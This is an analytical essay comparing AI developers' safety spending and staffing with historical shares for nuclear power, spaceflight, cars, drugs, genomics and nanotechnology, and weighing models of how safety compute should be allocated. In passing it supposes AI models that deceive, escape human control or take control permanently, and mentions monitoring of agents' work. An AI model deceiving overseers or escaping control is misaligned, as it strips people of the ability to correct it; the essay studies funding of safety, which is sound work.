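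The company does better if it spends the safety compute early. It then starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces this share to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its final level. The probability of catastrophe falls to 51%, and capability research keeps its 50% of compute throughout. What safety research finds early protects people for longer, and customers lose less when the compute that serves them is cut early, because the models are not yet as useful.

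Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The plan lowers this probability from 75% to 51%, which corresponds to lowering H from 1.39 to 0.71, so it removes about half of the danger. If the original probability is 25%, the same plan reduces it to 14%.

The size of this benefit comes mostly from the assumptions. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, along with its estimate that careful regulation could reduce the risk to 40%. The group gave both numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. Gan then treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and worked out how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. The model is therefore not independent evidence that safety research works.

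It also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the experts. In a test where the danger continued, one of Gan's plans with the same limit on lost services left a 99% chance of catastrophe. The main case also assumes that safety research doesn't make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield would doubt that assumption for many kinds of work.

The 14.8% is the most the company can spend on safety throughout the period, not the best possible share. It assumes that all the extra safety compute comes from customers and that they lose no more than 11.5%, a limit Gan chose. The model is more useful for deciding where the compute should come from. If capability research takes more than 64% of a company's compute, Gan finds it better to take extra safety compute from that research than from customers. Anthropic may be above this level. At least 73% of its compute spending doesn't serve paying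 customers, but that includes compute for free users as well as research.

### How fast safety research can absorb money

A company can raise its safety budget much faster than it can find good researchers and projects. Gan reports that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If R&D kept the same share of this spending, raising safety from 6% of R&D compute to a third in that year would have multiplied safety compute by 22.

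The shortage of people would be even worse at the level Jones recommends. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, 1% of US national income would pay for about 310,000 of them. Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at four leading companies. But Jones's figure doesn't have to go entirely to research, since he also considers slowing AI down, and the income lost by doing so would count toward the figure.

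Each additional dollar spent on safety also reduces risk by less as the safety budget grows. In Gan's model, letting customers lose 34.5% of the value of their services instead of 11.5% reduces the probability of catastrophe from 51% to 36%. Doubling the loss to 69% reduces the probability only to 30% if capability research keeps its full share.

AI may ease the shortage of researchers. The AI Futures Project expects more capable models to help with safety research, which is a reason to save some of the money for later. Early spending comes out best in Gan's model because the model holds the productivity of safety research constant. The best plan would shift compute from customers to safety over time only if safety research became more than three times as productive during the period. Nobody knows whether it will, and people would still have to check the models' work.

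Some safety work can use a lot of compute right away. The AI Futures Project mentions better monitoring of models in use, and would also let companies donate compute to non-profit safety groups. Monitoring needs grow with the number of customers, so a minimum that counted monitoring would be easier to meet. But a company could then meet the minimum with little or no new research.

If the minimum rises faster than the supply of good projects, companies will be tempted to relabel other work as safety research or fund weak projects. A gradual increase, like the one the AI Futures Project proposes, would reduce this problem. Congress dealt with it in the genome project by letting NIH spend less than 5% on ethics in years with too few good proposals. An AI minimum could have a similar exception, but somebody outside the company would have to judge the proposals, because a company that wanted to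 spend less could claim it had run out of good ideas.

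## Whether the AI share is low by historical standards

Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute is the only safety share that an AI developer has published. It is lower than safety's share of US reactor research in 1969, far lower than the 1986 share, and higher than the share for nanotechnology. Safety staff make up about the same share of the workforce at AI companies as they did at NASA. Nobody has published the figures needed for a fair comparison with drug trials.

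### The figures side by side

In the table, "good" evidence comes from official or audited records with a clear definition. "Fair" evidence has a gap or relies partly on an estimate, and "weak" evidence is an outsider's guess or a figure that nobody has explained properly.

| Technology | Period | What counts as safety | Divided by | Safety share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1969 | Federal research on reactor safety | Federal R&D on fission | About 10% | Fair |
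| Nuclear power | 1986 | Research on reactor safety | Research by the three main sponsors | About 40% | Fair |
| Nuclear power | Not stated | Safety equipment and procedures | Capital cost of a plant | 20–30% | Weak |
| Nuclear weapons | Build years | Preventing accidents and protecting workers | Programme cost | No figure | None |
| Crewed spaceflight | 1970 | Safety, reliability and quality staff | NASA staff | About 5% | Fair |
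| Crewed spaceflight | 1986 | Safety, reliability and quality staff | NASA staff | 2.3% | Good |
| Crewed spaceflight | 1990 | Safety, reliability and quality spending | NASA's R&D budget | About 4% | Good |
| Aviation | 2010 | NASA's aviation safety programme | NASA's aeronautics budget | At least 12% | Good |
| Aviation | 2024 | Safety research | The FAA's main research account | 59–74% | Fair |
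| Cars | 1963–64 | General Motors' safety research | Its sales | 0.008% | Weak |
| Cars | 2019 | Safety equipment | Price of a new car | 9.2% | Good |
| Drugs | 2024 | Toxicology, phase 1 and work after approval | Large companies' R&D | 15–30% | Fair |
| Drugs | 2024 | All clinical trials | Large companies' R&D | 52% | Fair |
| Genomics | 1990–2003 | Ethical, legal and social research | US genome budget | About 4.5% | Good, but mostly not safety |
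| Nanotechnology | 2006 | Research mainly about risk | Federal nanotechnology budget | 1.5–2.2% | Good |
| Nanotechnology | 2013 | Safety research as agencies reported it | Federal nanotechnology budget | 7.4% | Fair |
| AI | July 2026 | Anthropic's safety work | Its R&D compute | 6% | Fair |
| AI | March 2026 | Full-time safety staff | Staff of four companies | 3.4% | Weak |
| AI | 2026 | Safety papers | Papers at the main conferences | 8.3% | Fair |

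Most of these figures can't be compared with each other. The 9.2% for cars and the 20–30% for nuclear plants are for protective equipment, and there is no such figure for AI because Anthropic left its safety classifiers out of the 6%. AI can therefore be compared with other technologies only on research, staff and testing.

### Research compared with nuclear power and nanotechnology

The nuclear figures are shares of spending, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of compute. Safety research usually needs less compute than other AI research, so safety's share of Anthropic's research budget is probably above 6%, but outsiders can't tell how far above. Epoch AI divides the spending of three AI companies into R&D compute, other compute, staff and other costs, but has no separate figure for Anthropic's staff.

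Even if safety gets a larger share of salaries than of compute, its share of the total would probably still be below nuclear power's. Suppose compute accounts for 80% of Anthropic's research costs and salaries for the other 20%. If safety got 6% of the compute and 12% of the salaries, it would have 7.2% of the budget. With the same share of compute, it would need 26% of the salaries to reach nuclear power's 1969 share of 10%.

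A broader definition of safety work could close the gap with 1969 more easily than the gap with 1986. Anthropic leaves out work that improves both safety and capability. If that work took another 4% of its R&D compute, counting it would raise the share from 6% to 10%. Matching the 40% of 1986 would require counting another 34% of R&D compute, and a definition that broad would probably include a lot of ordinary model training.

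The 1969 share is the better comparison because the nuclear industry was expanding then, as AI is now. But the 1969 figure covers only federal money, and adding the reactor manufacturers' own spending on development might lower it. Anthropic's share is lower than nuclear power's, although the gap with 1969 is small enough that better data could remove it. This comparison covers only Anthropic, and the gap for the whole AI industry is wider if other developers spend a smaller share on safety.

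Anthropic's share, 6%, is about three to four times the 1.5–2.2% that independent reviewers found for nanotechnology in 2006, using a strict definition as Anthropic does. Agencies reported 7.4% for 2013, but they had been counting some work that was only loosely about risk. By a similarly loose count, Anthropic's share would probably be higher than 7.4%. Nanotechnology is a low standard, however, since few people think it could cause a catastrophe.

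### Staff compared with NASA

Olson estimates that four AI companies have 373 safety staff, which is 3.4% of their workforce. That share is between NASA's 2.3% in 1986 and its 5% in 1970. The estimate is rough, but any number from about 250 to 550 would put the AI companies within NASA's range.

NASA's safety staff mostly checked whether equipment met its requirements, while many AI safety staff do research. NASA also relied heavily on contractors, and its 2.3% excludes their inspectors. AI companies hire outside testers too, but probably not on that scale. The shares of in-house staff are similar, but AI's would probably be lower than NASA's if both counts included outside workers.

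### Testing compared with drug trials

Drug companies spent about 52% of their R&D money on clinical trials in 2024. No AI developer appears to publish what it spends on testing. Anthropic's 6% may include tests for dangerous abilities, but tests of how well a model performs would normally count as capability research. The equivalent for a drug company would be to count toxicology as safety spending but exclude phase 3 trials.

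There is a similar gap in the cost data for monitoring after release, which drug companies do by collecting reports of side effects. According to IT之家, Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' completed work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of these go to human reviewers. These counts don't show how much the monitoring costs.

Even with complete spending figures, comparing AI's safety share with that of other technologies could be misleading. A drug trial is expensive partly because doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and wait months or years for the results. An AI developer can put a model through thousands of test questions in an afternoon, so it could do more testing with a smaller share of its budget.

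Current AI tests also may not do the same job. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that a safety test has to be for a particular use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general, and a drug trial tests one treatment for one disease. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, say that a model's score on general puzzles is little evidence that it can safely help choose military targets. If they are right, counting all of a developer's testing as the equivalent of drug trials would overstate the AI share.

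AI testing and drug trials therefore cannot be compared on present evidence. If a developer published what it spends on monitoring and on tests for harm, a narrower comparison with the 15–30% for drugs would be possible.

### Three patterns in the historical record

People often expect safety's share of spending to start low and grow as a technology matures, and to rise after a disaster or when the law requires proof of safety before a product is sold. The table shows how well each pattern fits the eight technologies.

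| Technology | Rose with maturity | Rose after a disaster | Rose when safety became a condition of sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes, for research | Possibly | Not for research |
| Nuclear weapons | No figure | No figure | No such law |
| Crewed spaceflight | No | Probably | No such law |
| Aviation | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cars | Yes, for equipment | No single disaster | Yes, for equipment |
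| Drugs | Yes, for trials | Probably, through new laws | Probably |
| Genomics | No | No disaster | No such law |
| Nanotechnology | Only until 2013 | Rose without one | No general law |

Nuclear power, cars and drugs fit the idea that the share of spending on safety grows as a technology matures. But part of the rise in safety's share of reactor research came from the collapse of reactor development, and part of the rise for cars came from lower car prices. In the late 1960s, when the nuclear industry was growing fastest, the government cut research on the safety of the most common reactors.

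In crewed spaceflight, NASA's safety share fell by about half between 1970 and 1986. Nanotechnology's safety share fell from 7.4% in 2013 to 2.4% in 2024, partly because other research grew. The genome project's share stayed close to the percentage its agencies had set. The safety share of the FAA's research account has grown since 2001, largely because the definition broadened.

AI safety's share of conference papers grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Anthropic has published only one estimate of its safety compute, so outsiders can't tell whether safety's share of its spending has grown similarly. The historical cases give little reason to assume that this share will rise without a deliberate decision to raise it.

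The effect of disasters is easier to see in laws than in budgets. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses thalidomide to argue for regulating AI, and says that rules such as the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 contributed to a more than thousandfold improvement in aviation safety. That is evidence about the results of regulation, but it doesn't show how much anyone spent. US drug companies' R&D investment grew at about the same rate just before and after the 1962 drug law that followed the thalidomide scandal.

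NASA gave its safety offices more money after the Challenger accident, but the surviving figures are for staff in 1986 and spending in 1990, so they don't show how much the share rose. Federal research on reactor safety grew around the time of the Three Mile Island accident, but much of that growth came from a test reactor planned long before the accident. The FAA's reported safety share showed no clear jump after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

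Safety can gain funding or political attention without a disaster. The share of nanotechnology spending that went to safety more than doubled between 2006 and 2013 because of pressure from scientists, campaigners and Congress. Car safety became a political issue in the 1960s without any single disaster.

Legal conditions on sale seem to raise safety spending the most, but mainly spending on testing and equipment. Drug companies have to run trials before they can sell a drug, and trials now take about half of their R&D money. But much of the growth in trial costs came decades after the 1962 law, so the law may not explain all of it. Federal standards account for about two-thirds of the cost of safety equipment in cars, although carmakers certify their own models.

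Nuclear power is the main exception. Utilities needed a licence to build or run a reactor, yet the government cut safety research in the late 1960s while it kept granting permits. The evidence on aviation certification costs is too weak to test the pattern.

A law requiring AI developers to prove their models safe would therefore probably raise spending on tests, filters and documentation. It might hardly change Anthropic's 6% unless developers needed new research to pass the tests.

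### Past programmes may have spent the wrong amount

Historical shares show what people spent, which may have been far from the best amount. Companies may spend too little on safety research, as the National Research Council argued in 1986 about nuclear power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the same problem is likely in AI, where safety research mostly produces ideas and methods that competitors can use without paying. If companies underspent in the past, an AI developer that spends the same share could also be spending too little.

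*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance could help fund AI safety research. If AI companies had to insure themselves through a body they owned together, they would in effect be paying for joint safety research. US utilities already share the cost of nuclear research through a joint institute.

Safety spending can also be too high. If the economist Sam Peltzman was right that the 1962 drug law did more harm than good, the drug industry's high share is a poor target for AI.

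Past shares are more useful when later evidence shows how the spending worked out. The Challenger investigators thought NASA's safety organisation was too weak in 1986, so it is worrying that the share of staff working on safety is only slightly larger at AI companies. In 2019, the economic savings from car safety equipment were about five times its cost, so spending 9.2% of a car's price on it was clearly not too much overall, though this doesn't show whether the last few devices were worth buying.

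### A share doesn't show the amount or the quality of the work

The main sponsors of US reactor research spent about $131 million on safety in 1986, or roughly $390 million in today's dollars. Anthropic probably spends $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year on compute for safety, so one AI company may be spending three to five times as much as those sponsors combined. AI safety research is therefore well funded compared with nuclear safety research in dollar terms, but not as a share of spending.

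Whether to compare amounts or shares depends on whether the safety problem grows with the technology. If researchers need to solve a fixed list of problems, the amount matters and the share is almost irrelevant. If every new generation of models brings new problems, safety research has to grow as capability research does, and the share is a better guide. Gan assumes an extreme form of the second situation, in which safety learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the amount, so a company that doubled all its compute would learn no faster about safety. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a good method for detecting deception in one model may also work on the next.

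Neither number shows whether the money was well spent. The delays to the reactor safety tests in Idaho, for example, raised safety spending without adding knowledge. A very low share can still show that a company has given safety very little attention.

### Some records exist because of accidents

NASA's staff figures are well known because Congress demanded them after seven astronauts died. General Motors revealed its research spending when a senator asked about it at a hearing. Investigators look hardest at organisations that have failed, so the record may contain too many programmes that neglected safety. An AI company could then look normal because it is being compared with unusually bad examples.

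This problem doesn't affect most of the table. The figures for genomics, nanotechnology and drugs come from regular budgets and surveys, and those for reactor research come mainly from official accounts and a review of research sponsors. The problem most affects the comparison with NASA, which is the one in which AI's share looks about normal.

The AI figures are also biased, because Anthropic chose to publish its share, and a company with a much smaller share would have less reason to. Comparing a company that volunteered its figure with an organisation under investigation is likely to make AI look better than it should.

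### AI's possible harms are larger and less well understood

Even the worst nuclear accident did limited damage, but some researchers fear that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from humans. If that is a real possibility, a share that was adequate for reactors could be far too small for AI.

A larger possible harm is a reason to spend more only if the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's economic model, the best amount to spend ranges from nothing to a large part of national income. It depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the spending helps, and neither can be determined from history.

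However, some past technologies were also poorly understood at first. In the late 1960s, experts didn't know whether a reactor's main safety features would work in a major accident. This is another reason to compare AI with the early years of nuclear power, when research still had to answer basic questions, rather than with mature industries that mostly check products against known dangers.

The main difference is that some AI harms, such as humans permanently losing control of AI, could not be repaired later. The US government put off dealing with Hanford's nuclear waste for decades and can still pay to clean it up, though at enormous cost. Building first and dealing with safety later, as the weapons programme did, would therefore be much more dangerous for AI.

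### The misuse of nuclear comparisons

Khlaaf and Myers West object to a different use of nuclear history. They argue that AI companies and safety groups compare AI's dangers with those of nuclear technology, then use a supposed arms race with China to justify dropping the safety standards that nuclear engineers developed. They also reject the comparison with the nuclear arms race, because AI is not itself a weapon and its military abilities are hard to verify.

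These standards begin with a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He chose that limit because people already accept everyday risks of that size, but he wanted designers to aim far lower. Starr thought experts should estimate the risks and a democratic society should decide which to accept.

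Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now do both. They criticise company promises that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", because the companies give no probability and don't define a catastrophe. By contrast, the strictest engineering level they describe allows a protective system to fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed.

Their paper is about military AI and doesn't discuss budgets, but its argument also applies to the share of spending that goes to safety. AI has no agreed limits on risk, so a company could spend the 25% that ptd proposes without anyone knowing whether its models were safe enough.

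Other researchers are more hopeful about learning from nuclear safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies that treat nuclear and aviation regulators as models for AI oversight, along with studies of nuclear liability law and accident reporting. One proposal would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance. Khlaaf and Myers West could probably accept this if elected governments set the limits and each test was for a particular use. In both cases, the lessons from nuclear power concern rules and institutions, not the share of spending that goes to safety.

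Engineers can count pump failures, but there is no comparable way to measure how often a new kind of AI model will escape human control. Khlaaf and Myers West would assess each use separately. This makes sense for a system that selects military targets, but it is less helpful for a danger that could arise in many uses, or while a company is still developing a model. The two dismiss the largest of these dangers as speculative, while Bengio and colleagues consider them serious enough to justify spending a third of AI research budgets on safety. Nobody can calculate the share that AI safety needs without agreed limits on risk and a way to measure whether models meet them.
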